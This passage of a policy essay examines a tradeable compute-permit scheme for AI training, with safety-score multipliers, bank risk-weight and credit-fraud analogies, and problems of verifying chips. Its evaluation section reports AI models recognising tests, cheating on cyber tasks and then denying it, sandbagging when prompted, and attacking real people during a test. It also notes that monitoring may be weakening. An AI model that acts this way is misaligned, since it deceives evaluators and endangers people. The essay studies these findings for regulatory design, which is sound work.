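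Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute, and enough for 13 clusters as large as the one in the example. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these chips, and the rest is inferred from smuggling that nobody detected. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the existence of smuggling as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. This uncertainty is a problem for a market because a regulator cannot determine whether its cap is holding when the number of missing chips could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

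According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. The conspirators allegedly sent at least $510 million worth to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. They are also accused of filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors, and later using some to prepare for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

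The three defendants had links to the server maker Super Micro. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

If the allegations are true, a register based on serial numbers could have shown no discrepancy while the real servers were in China. The owner would have reported that the chips were idle. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch equipment on and verify the chip's identity using the cryptographic key inside it, a test that a dummy cannot pass.

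Compute permits would add a reason to hide chips, even within a single country. In the example, each chip uses $4,500 worth of permits in 46 days. An unregistered chip that ran all year at the same rate would save its owner about $35,000.

### Which checks exist

The table shows how far each method had come by late 2026, and who would have to make companies accept it.

| Check | Status | Who would have to compel it |
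|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed | Commerce Department for exported chips; probably Congress for chips that stay in the United States |
| Cloud reporting | Logs in use for billing; regular FLOP reports to a regulator proposed | Lawmakers, or the Commerce Department as a condition of export licences |
| Location checks | Prototype tested; Nvidia has announced that some foreign cloud companies must use its tool | Nvidia by contract, or Congress |
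| Data-center inspection | In use for exported chips | Commerce Department, with foreign governments' cooperation; probably a new law for domestic sites |
| Proof of a chip's identity | Built into advanced chips | Regulators, who would have to require owners to use it |
| Proof of what a chip computed | Proposed | Governments, acting through chip makers |

A registry would help a permit market most, because the other checks need a list of chips to compare against. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the Commerce Department could use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could then pick serial numbers from the list at random and ask owners to send those chips to the nearest US embassy within a day or two. An owner who had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle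 to get them back in time.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each customer's total computing use twice a year, backed by billing records. Most of the data already exist, so this could start fairly quickly. The proposal would not cover a developer that owns its data centers unless the law required the developer to report its own use and let someone else check the report.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its own key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels only 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal must go both ways. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But a chip that is switched off cannot reply, and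 somebody who took over a trusted server could fake the result. CSET still judged this the best method when physical inspections back it up, and recommended that a certified third party run the servers. A permit regulator could use it to learn where a chip is, but not how many operations the chip has performed.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the location-tracking requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet a congressman who sponsored the bill later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In mid-November, senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defense act.

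Nvidia then acted without waiting for a law. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require certain foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which confirms the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. A dominant supplier can impose such terms by contract because its customers have few alternatives. But Nvidia announced this just before its chief executive was due to testify to the Senate about export controls, so the decision is not proof that private companies will do the policing on their own.

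The closest equivalent to a smokestack monitor would be a chip, or a sealed device attached to it, that recorded what the chip computed in a form its owner could not alter. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, found no consensus on whether this could work between rival countries. Optimists expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible. A domestic regulator can manage with weaker proof, since it can send inspectors and prosecute people who tamper with equipment.

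Governments are developing most of these tools for exported chips, but a US permit market would mainly need to measure the computing power that American companies use in American data centers, where export controls give officials little leverage.

### Data centers abroad

A developer could also escape a national cap by renting chips in another country. US export controls had the same gap, because Chinese companies could use restricted chips over the internet without importing them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026).

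As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 2,400 A100s. Data centers that operate as a unit count as one, and a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

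A permit scheme could use these answers about who is behind a run and which sites belong together, but it would need a different unit, because the rule limits how much capacity a customer can use at once and does not count operations. A customer with 2,000 A100s stays under the limit whether it uses them for a week or a year, though it would perform about 52 times as many operations in a year.

Countries would also have to agree on which of them collects permits for a training run. Suppose an American developer trains a model in Malaysia. If the United States requires permits only for runs on its own territory, and Malaysia only for runs by Malaysian developers, the developer owes no permits at all. If the two countries swapped rules, it would owe permits to both. A joint market would need a single rule, and Malaysian officials would have to let somebody verify the logs of data centers in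 Malaysia.

### Why the same compute does more each year

Even an exact count of FLOP would measure a model's danger only indirectly. Heim and Koessler support using compute as a first filter because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and regulators can estimate it before training starts. But they also call it an "imperfect proxy for risk" and argue that it should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. A small model may be dangerous if it is trained for a dangerous purpose, and some models that need a lot of compute are fairly harmless. Safety evaluations measure risk more directly, though they are harder to standardize.

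The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A ton of carbon dioxide from a power plant, by contrast, has much the same effect on the climate this year as next year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. That estimate is a few years old, and the pace may have changed. At the estimated rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve four times in three years, so a cap of 1,000 units would then allow what 16,000 units had allowed at the start. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about 60% every year.

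According to the same article, a dollar buys more FLOP every year. If chip prices halve, a developer pays less for the same number of operations but owes the same number of permits. If a better algorithm halves the number of operations, both the cost and the number of permits fall. A regulator that sees a capability getting cheaper therefore cannot tell from the price alone how far to cut its cap.

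Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A cap that ignored this stage would miss much of the gain. Even if the cap included it, it would count only operations, and some of the largest improvements need relatively few.

This makes it risky to let companies save permits for later, as many emissions markets do. At the nine-month rate, 100 permits saved for three years would allow a developer to do what required 1,600 when they were saved. A regulator could make permits expire after a few months, as Surat's did, or reduce their value each year on a published schedule. To set that schedule, it would need to know how quickly algorithms were improving, and the companies it regulated would hold much of the best evidence.

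## Safety scores that change how many permits a developer needs

Under Christoph's scheme, the risk multiplier would depend on evaluators' judgement of a model's safety, so even an exact count of FLOP would not determine how many permits the developer owed.

### What a lower score is worth

Suppose a run needs permits worth $200 million at a multiplier of 1.0. A safety score that lowers the multiplier to 0.8 saves the developer $40 million, or $2 million for each 0.01 reduction. If the regulator tightens the cap and the permit price doubles, the same score saves $80 million, so developers would press evaluators hardest when the regulator was most worried about new models.

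Suppose also that good safeguards cost $30 million. Without a multiplier, the developer loses the full $30 million. If the safeguards earn it a multiplier of 0.8, it comes out $10 million ahead. But if it can get the same score by spending $5 million on looking safer instead, it comes out $35 million ahead.

The formula for hidden compute suggests that the fine for gaming a score would have to exceed $360 million if the regulator can prove one case in ten and also collects the missing $40 million. Proving the gaming is the harder problem, because a developer that trains its model on the kinds of questions evaluators usually ask may never make a false statement, whereas one that hides chips has to falsify a record.

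Developers would also have a reason to game a direct rule based on the same evaluation. If a developer must pass a test before a run that would earn it $1 billion, passing is worth $1 billion. A multiplier makes less depend on each result, but it also gives developers that would pass easily a reason to inflate their scores.

### Bank capital and risk weights

Christoph cites bank regulation as the precedent. Banks lend mostly other people's money, so regulators require them to fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. The basic requirement is 8% of the loan times a risk weight, so an unsecured loan of €100 needs €8 of capital at a weight of 100% and €4 at a weight of 50%.

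The Basel I agreement of 1988 sorted loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed risk weight. Within a group, a loan to a risky company required no more capital than a loan to a safe one, but it paid more interest. Banks could therefore raise their profits by choosing the riskier borrowers in each group. This is the best argument for finer risk weights, and it applies to compute permits too, since a flat rule requires as many permits from a careful developer as from a careless one.

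Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate weights with their own models. The main input was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The resulting capital requirement for an unsecured loan of €100 averaged €1.90 for the quarter of loans that banks rated safest and €13.50 for the quarter they rated riskiest.

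### How German banks scored their own loans

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under flat weights. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the first affected its capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the model-based approach, with data on loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

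| | Loans whose estimates affected capital | Loans under flat weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Different kinds of borrower might explain these averages, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year. Estimates of the same company's chance of default were still 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital.

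The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Capital requirements rise steeply at low default probabilities, so understating the risk of an apparently safe loan saves more capital than making the same understatement for a risky one. Banks predicted that 0.06% of the safest-rated quarter of loans would default, but 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower default probabilities for the same company. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

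The gap appeared in every year of the study, including the recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their flat-weight loans. Both findings count against the financial crisis as the explanation, although a model built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a recession. The higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were riskier, though this evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

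Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. The problem was mainly in new loans. Banks' estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have left unfavorable impressions of a borrower out of the model once including them raised the amount of capital the bank had to hold.

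The approved models also ranked companies by likelihood of default better than the models still awaiting approval did, but the probabilities they gave were too low. The same could happen with AI evaluations, and if every multiplier were too low, correct rankings would not protect the cap.

### Why trading makes scoring errors worse

Some of the German gap may have come from what economists call the winner's curse, rather than from deliberate understatement. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model estimates the lowest risk can offer the best terms, so it wins the loan and only its estimate enters the records.

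A permit market would have a similar effect. Suppose permits cost $1 million each, and a developer with a multiplier of 1.0 needs one permit per unit of compute. Two equally risky developers each expect to earn $900,000 from another unit, before paying for permits. Evaluators correctly score one developer at 1.0 and mistakenly score the other at 0.8. The first would lose $100,000 on the extra unit, so it doesn't buy another permit. The second needs only 0.8 permits, which cost $800,000, so it buys them and gains $100,000. Even if evaluators are right on average, developers whose risks they underestimate end up buying more of the permits.

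The German data are consistent with this. Banks that adopted their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. Lending grew most to borrowers with low estimated risk, for whom the estimates were least accurate. Lower capital requirements would have encouraged some of that lending even if every estimate had been correct.

### How regulators took back control

Later rules kept risk weights but gave banks less freedom to set them. The Basel III reforms of 2017 raised the lowest default probability that a bank may use, specified more closely how banks must make their estimates, and limited how far a bank's model can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. In the same year, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Checking the models alone took about as many people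 as running the American sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide markets.

American regulators want to go further. The largest US banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet whichever is stricter, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A March proposal would remove banks' own models for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that on December 1 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its new capital rules.

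Independent evaluators would do the scoring in Christoph's scheme, so the developer would have less control over it than a German bank had. Behn and colleagues doubt that models supplied by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too. They did not test this, and they concede that they would expect less bias from such models.

AI regulators would also have far less data for detecting mistakes. The German study had almost 238,000 yearly observations of loans under banks' own models. Suppose there are 50 high-stakes training runs a year, and evaluators put the chance of a serious incident at 1% per run when it is really 2%. The regulator would expect one incident every two years but see one a year on average. After a decade, it might have seen ten incidents instead of five. If the evaluators were right, the chance of seeing that many would be only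 about 3%. By then, the models and tests would have changed many times.

### Whether AI evaluations can bear this weight

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent". A model is misaligned if it does not reliably do what its developers intend. A misalignment test has to predict what a model will do, rather than show what it can do as a capability test does. That prediction is harder if the model behaves differently when it appears to recognize a test.

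According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests. The rate was higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those involving resistance to shutdown. This makes a good result harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

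A bad result can be hard to interpret too. In July 2026, a later model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, the model often concluded, without a valid reason, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

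Anthropic investigated the same incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Under a permit scheme, improved training might justify lowering the multiplier from 1.0 to 0.8, while greater awareness of tests would justify no reduction. For the developer, $40 million would depend on a question that two well-informed investigators could not settle.

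Cheating also affects capability tests. UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI warned that its monitor may have missed some attempts, so its counts are minimum estimates. Undetected cheating would make a model look more capable than it is, and a multiplier based on dangerous capabilities might then require the developer to hold too many permits.

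A score that makes a model look safer than it is would save the developer money by reducing the number of permits it needs. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes UK AISI's finding that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, with no evidence so far that they do so spontaneously. This finding is less reassuring in a permit market, where a developer could have a financial reason to induce the underperformance.

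### Choosing which results to show

A developer can also gain by testing many versions of a model and submitting only the one that scores best. Suppose it has ten equally safe versions, and random variation in the tests gives them multipliers with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will average about 0.92. Submitting that version saves about $15 million, even though every test result is genuine. The regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to register each official test in advance and counting all the results, but it could not easily count tests that developers run privately beforehand.

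Developers also control much of the information about what happens after release. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such reports are useful, but a company that reports voluntarily also chooses what counts as an incident, and it might count fewer if each report could raise its multiplier.

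Tuning models to known tests is a recognized problem even without permits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, has a section on contamination (test material getting into a model's training) and "Goodharting". Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Evaluators who validate a test on today's models can't assume it will work as well once developers earn $40 million for passing.

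Evaluators may also find it harder to detect misbehavior in future models. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehavior were weakening, some faster than expected. If a model becomes harder to monitor, that is a reason to raise its multiplier, but the multiplier could fall instead because evaluators detect less misbehavior.

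Timing is another difficulty, because a developer needs permits before a training run, when there is no finished model to test. Evaluators could score the developer's safeguards and previous model, but the new model may behave differently. The regulator could instead set a provisional multiplier and correct it after training, but the developer would then begin the run without knowing its full cost.

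### Making the scores harder to game

Secret tests would stop developers from training models on the exact questions, but a model could still recognize that it was in a test. Secret tests may also be hard to defend when a result costs a company tens of millions of dollars. The Federal Reserve faces a similar conflict over its stress test, which estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession and helps set their capital requirements. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes were meant to improve transparency and public accountability and to make capital requirements less volatile.

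An AI regulator could publish its scoring method and old questions while keeping the current ones secret. Rotating the questions would limit what developers learned from each round, but scores from different years would be harder to compare. Averaging scores over two years would be a mistake if a test uncovered a new danger, because a developer whose multiplier should jump from 0.8 to 1.4 would get 1.1 and pay $60 million more instead of $120 million.

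If the state chose the evaluators, developers could not shop around for a lenient one. Honest evaluators would still disagree, so the regulator might appoint two and use the higher multiplier, much as the largest American banks must currently meet the stricter of two capital requirements. With the same random variation as before, this would cost the average developer about $6 million more. A second evaluator would not help if both relied on tests with the same flaw.

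Wide score bands would do less to deter gaming than they appear to, because they concentrate the gains among fewer developers without lowering the average. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100 and gaming can add three points. If the multiplier falls smoothly from 1.0 to 0.8 across that range, three points are worth $2.4 million to almost every developer. If the multiplier instead drops from 1.0 to 0.8 at a score of 75, three points are worth $40 million to the 6% of developers just below the line and nothing to the rest, so the average gain is still $2.4 million. Bands do let the regulator focus retests on developers who score just above the line, but they give a developer well inside a band no financial reason to improve, which was the original complaint about flat bank rules.

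A multiplier that could rise above 1.0 but never fall below it would protect the cap better, because 1,000 permits could never cover more than 1,000 units of reported compute, no matter how wrong the evaluators were. A surcharge for a failed test is also easier to justify than a discount for a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behavior under the same suspicion deserves less weight.

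Developers would still want to avoid the surcharge, since hiding a result that would raise the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.5 would save $100 million. The regulator would therefore need a harsh default for missing tests, like the one for missing smokestack data, or developers would avoid looking for problems. This approach would also lose much of the reward for exceptional safety that attracted Christoph to the idea.

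The remaining option is to correct scores after incidents. If a developer bought permits based on a score of 0.8 and an incident showed that the score should have been 1.5, the developer could owe another $140 million. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on monitoring models in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing authorization. Real use reveals problems that a short test can miss, and a developer that expects a later correction has less to gain from a score that is too low.

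Later payments cannot undo a disaster, however. A $140 million charge for each revealed mistake also gives developers a strong reason to conceal incidents, so the penalty for concealment would have to be much larger than the charge. The regulator would also need sources of information that the developer does not control, such as customers, outside researchers and protected whistleblowers.

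## Credits issued for things that did not happen

Credits can loosen a cap, because a company earns them for something the cap does not cover, such as cutting emissions in another country, and sells them to a company that has to comply. In 2009, companies in the EU carbon market surrendered 78 million credits from developing countries, enough to cover 4.2% of their emissions, according to *International Offsets and the EU 2009* (Elsworth and Worthington, 2010), a report for the campaign group Sandbag.

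A false credit can be fabricated or inflated. A fabricated credit represents something that never happened, such as the production of fuel that nobody made. An inflated credit has some real activity behind it, but the activity would have happened anyway, or somebody enlarged it to earn credits.

An inspector can often expose a fabricated credit by visiting the site. An inflated credit may come from a real factory with accurate meters, because the error is in the baseline, the estimate of what the factory would have emitted without the credits. Regulators call a cut in emissions "additional" if it would not have happened without the income from credits. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which awarded credits to projects in developing countries, asked applicants to show that their project would be a bad investment without that income.

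Suppose investors will build a wind farm if it returns at least 8% a year, and a guaranteed electricity price raises the return to 9%. The project is not additional, because they would build it without credits. If the government lowers the guaranteed price and the return falls to 7%, the same wind farm qualifies for credits. A government can therefore help its companies earn credits by cutting its own subsidy. Elsworth and Worthington report that after China reduced its guaranteed price for wind power, the UN board in charge of the mechanism ruled that some Chinese wind farms were not additional.

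### One false credit, one extra ton

A market that caps emissions at 1,000 tons and also accepts 100 credits lets its factories emit 1,100 tons. If each credit represents a real one-ton cut elsewhere, world emissions are the same as under the cap alone. If 60 of the credits are false, world emissions are 60 tons higher, even though every factory has complied with the law.

Regulators could demand more than one credit per ton. The European Commission suggested such an exchange rate in 2010, and Elsworth and Worthington give five credits for one ton as an example. In the market above, 100 credits represent 40 tons of real cuts, so a rate of 2.5 credits per ton would cancel the harm if the same projects kept applying, but they probably would not. If companies will pay €11 to cover a ton, each credit would earn only €4.40. A genuine project that spends €8 to cut a ton would lose money and drop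 out, but a fraudster who spends almost nothing would still profit. The share of false credits would then rise, and a rate of 2.5 would no longer cancel the harm.

### Biodiesel that nobody made

The largest known fabrications in the United States took place under the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires refiners and importers to ensure that the country uses a minimum volume of renewable fuel each year. Producers assign credits, called renewable identification numbers, to every batch they make. EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) explains that a refiner can comply by buying the credits without the fuel. That made fraud easier, because a refiner that buys only the credits expects no delivery and so would not notice that the fuel was missing.

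Rodney Hailey registered his Baltimore company, Clean Green Fuel, with EPA as a biodiesel producer. Between March 2009 and December 2010, he sold more than 35 million credits for 23 million gallons of fuel. The company had made no fuel and had no plant that could make it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of "Clean Green Fuel" Sentenced to Over 12 Years*.

Two EPA inspectors visited Hailey's headquarters in July 2010, after a complaint. He could not tell them exactly where the plant was. He said that he collected used cooking oil from 2,700 restaurants, that only his drivers knew the restaurants' names, and that he could not name the drivers. The scheme still ran for another five months. The criminal investigation began because somebody told a county police detective about the many luxury cars parked outside Hailey's house.

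Jeffrey Gunselman, the owner of Absolute Fuels in Texas, had no biodiesel plant. He made 51 false production reports to EPA and spent some of the proceeds on a Gulfstream airplane and a military tank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bio-diesel Fuel Company Owner Sentenced To 188 Months In Federal Prison*. Philip Rivkin ran Green Diesel, which had a facility in Houston. The department's *Houston Man Sentenced to More Than 10 Years in Prison* states that it never produced any biodiesel and that Rivkin created false records to hide this.

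| | Clean Green Fuel | Absolute Fuels | Green Diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme began | March 2009 | September 2010 | About February 2009 |
| Size of the fraud | Over 35 million credits, sold for $9.1 million | Credits sold for $41.8 million | Over 60 million credits |
| Prison sentence | 151 months | 188 months | 121 months |
| Restitution | $42.2 million | $55.0 million | Over $87 million |

An inspector who visited Hailey and Gunselman before EPA accepted their first credits would probably have exposed them. At Green Diesel, the inspector would also have needed to check that the equipment was making fuel, for example by comparing deliveries of raw material with reported output. Neither check requires the continuous monitoring that power plants need, because each only has to establish whether any fuel was made.

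### Making buyers responsible

A refiner that buys a false credit has little reason to complain if the regulator accepts it. The US EPA tried to change that by making every regulated company that sold or used an invalid credit liable for it, an approach it called "buyer beware". The buyer of a false credit could face a civil penalty and had to replace the credit with a valid one.

EPA enforced this rule against large companies. It sent 24 notices of violation to users of Hailey's credits (EPA, *Clean Green Fuels, LLC Notice of Violations*). The companies that settled over Gunselman's credits included BP, Citgo and Exxon Mobil (EPA, *Absolute Fuels Administrative Settlement Agreements*). By April 2012, EPA had announced settlements with 30 fuel companies over the two frauds (Voegele 2012, *EPA Levies Administrative Fines for Invalid Biodiesel RINs*).

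So experienced oil companies bought credits from plants that did not exist, at a time when the law held them responsible. Some simple arithmetic may explain it. Hailey sold his credits for about 26 cents each, but the court ordered him to pay more than 20 companies restitution of about $1.20 per credit, probably because replacements cost much more. An average victim therefore held at most 1.75 million credits. Before the scandals, such a buyer might have put the chance that a registered producer was a complete fraud at 0.1%, and the chance that EPA would find out at 50%. Its expected loss was then

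1.75 million × $1.20 × 0.1% × 50% = $1,050,

which would not pay for a proper inspection. Each of the other buyers faced the same sum, so nobody went to look.

After the scandals, the same buyer might have raised its estimate of fraud from 0.1% to 5%. The expected loss is then $52,500, so a $30,000 inspection is worth paying for. But if a small producer has only 200,000 credits to sell, the expected loss is $6,000, which is less than the inspection would cost, and the cheapest way to avoid the loss is to buy from somebody else.

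Liability made buyers care whether credits were real, but only after EPA had shown that it would enforce the liability rule. EPA found that refiners began to audit producers themselves and that some bought only from producers they trusted. Much of the harm fell on honest small producers, who had difficulty selling their credits, and trading slowed across the market. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Hailey's fraud forced some small biodiesel companies out of business.

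In 2014, EPA added a voluntary quality-assurance program that lets many buyers rely on one audit. An independent auditor visits the plant, reviews records, and checks that the producer used enough raw material to make the fuel it reported and that the number of credits matches the volume of fuel. If an audited credit later proves invalid, a buyer who meets certain conditions has a defence against civil penalties.

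From 2014 to 2016, buyers could use invalid audited credits for up to 2% of their annual obligation without having to replace them. For a refiner that needed 500 million credits a year, the limit was 10 million. This made audited credits safer to buy, but it meant that a small part of the required fuel might never be produced.

EPA had also proposed a stricter type of audit, in which the auditor would monitor production continuously and would have to replace invalid credits if the producer failed to. The auditor's liability would be capped at 2% of the credits it had approved in that year and the previous four. This would have given auditors a strong reason to be careful, but they also needed a financial guarantee that could supply the replacements at once. Many found it too expensive and risky, and EPA allowed this type of audit only until the end of 2014.

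Auditors can still receive false documents, and exaggerated output is harder to spot than a plant that does not exist. In May 2026, a court sentenced Christopher Burdett, who owned a Florida biofuel company, to 18 months in prison. He and his general manager had vastly overstated the company's output, given auditors false information about its production and customers, and generated more than $7 million in fraudulent credits, according to the IRS's *Fort Pierce man sentenced to 18 months in prison*.

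Large companies have more to lose than a firm like Hailey's. Chevron told the government in 2023 that it had generated more than 2.2 million credits for diesel that had already earned credits. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement in March 2026 under which Chevron pays just over $1 million and has retired credits worth about $3.6 million.

### Germany's climate projects in China

Germany requires oil companies to reduce the emissions from the fuels they sell. Until 2025, they could meet part of this duty with credits for upstream emission reductions, which are cuts made before crude oil reaches a refinery. A typical project captured gas that an oil field would otherwise burn off. The developer hired a private body to check the project, and the German Environment Agency then decided whether to approve it. According to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag, the agency approved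 projects in China without doing its own checks.

The agency approved 66 projects in China. DW, the German broadcaster, examined project documents and identified at least 16 that were very probably fraudulent. In almost all of them, somebody had submitted an existing installation as new. This practice falls between fabrication and inflation, because the equipment may be real and may keep gas out of the air, but the credits did not cause that reduction. An inspector would see working machinery, and would need purchase records or old satellite images to discover that it was not new.

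Other projects seem to have claimed savings for work that had not been done. *A hunt for dubious carbon credits* (Sorge, White and Warren, 2026) describes Bloomberg reporters' visits to sites in China's Changqing oilfield in November 2025. The projects there had claimed savings of almost 120,000 tons, and their developers had registered them with Austria, Poland and Luxembourg. The reporters found one site still under development, with no sign of the equipment that was supposed to trap the emissions.

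Outsiders could have checked some of the German projects online. Every project document gave the site's coordinates on its front page, so "it was easy to just google it", a whistleblower named Elek told Fortune (2024). Elek ran a German biogas company that competed with the Chinese credits. He said the suspect credits had caused market prices to collapse by about 80%, and his company declared itself insolvent. His case suggests that regulators should look for informants among honest competitors. The buyer and seller of a false credit may both be content, but a competitor loses money and often knows what a real project looks like. Regulators can help competitors spot false credits by publishing the location and details of every project.

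Estimates of the damage vary widely. Fortune cites an industry group's figure of up to $5 billion. Germany has withdrawn credits for 2.1 million tons, which would be worth about €92 million at the price of about €44 a ton that one of the projects received. Other projects may have sold at higher prices, but the two figures clearly measure different things, and the larger one may include losses to competitors.

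In September 2024, the German Environment Agency (UBA) refused to release credits for about 215,000 tons from eight Chinese projects, according to its announcement, *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*. The agency had hired a law firm whose partner in China acted as its "eyes and ears". Some project owners refused to allow inspections, which the agency treated as strong evidence that they could not or would not meet their obligations. Clean Energy Wire's *German environment minister promises better fraud prevention* reports that the government had already stopped new registrations.

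By May 2026, German authorities had classed 45 projects as suspicious and withdrawn the credits of 30, and almost all the project sponsors were appealing. *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects*, published in August, reports that six of the 30 decisions were final. The other 24 were still under investigation, so not all 45 projects can be called fraudulent.

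Prosecutors investigated 17 employees of the private bodies that checked the projects, but closed the case in January 2026 for lack of evidence. German law does not allow them to prosecute the companies. A spokesperson for the German Environment Agency told Sorge and colleagues that a project can be unlawful under administrative law without anybody committing a crime. The state had also required financial security from project sponsors, and according to the agency, prosecutors suspected that deception had prevented the state from claiming it.

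Germany treated buyers quite differently than the United States did. The customs authority said that the oil companies would pay no penalty because they had bought the credits in good faith. The buyers included BP and Exxon Mobil, whose American businesses had settled with EPA over Absolute Fuels. That experience evidently did not lead these groups to check every credit they bought elsewhere. A German businessman who dealt with the Chinese side told DW that the documents "looked wonderful". American-style liability might not have prevented the German purchases, but good faith is a weak standard when the coordinates on the front page lead to the wrong place.

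### Paying factories to burn their waste

A credit can be worthless even without fraud. Factories that make HCFC-22, a gas used in refrigeration, also produce a little HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, as waste, which they can release or burn. The Clean Development Mechanism gave them credits for burning it, counting each ton as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide.

Imagine a factory that makes 10,000 tons of HCFC-22 a year and sells it for €1,500 a ton, which brings in €15 million. It also produces three tons of HFC-23 for every 100 tons of HCFC-22, or 300 tons in total. If it burns all of this, it earns

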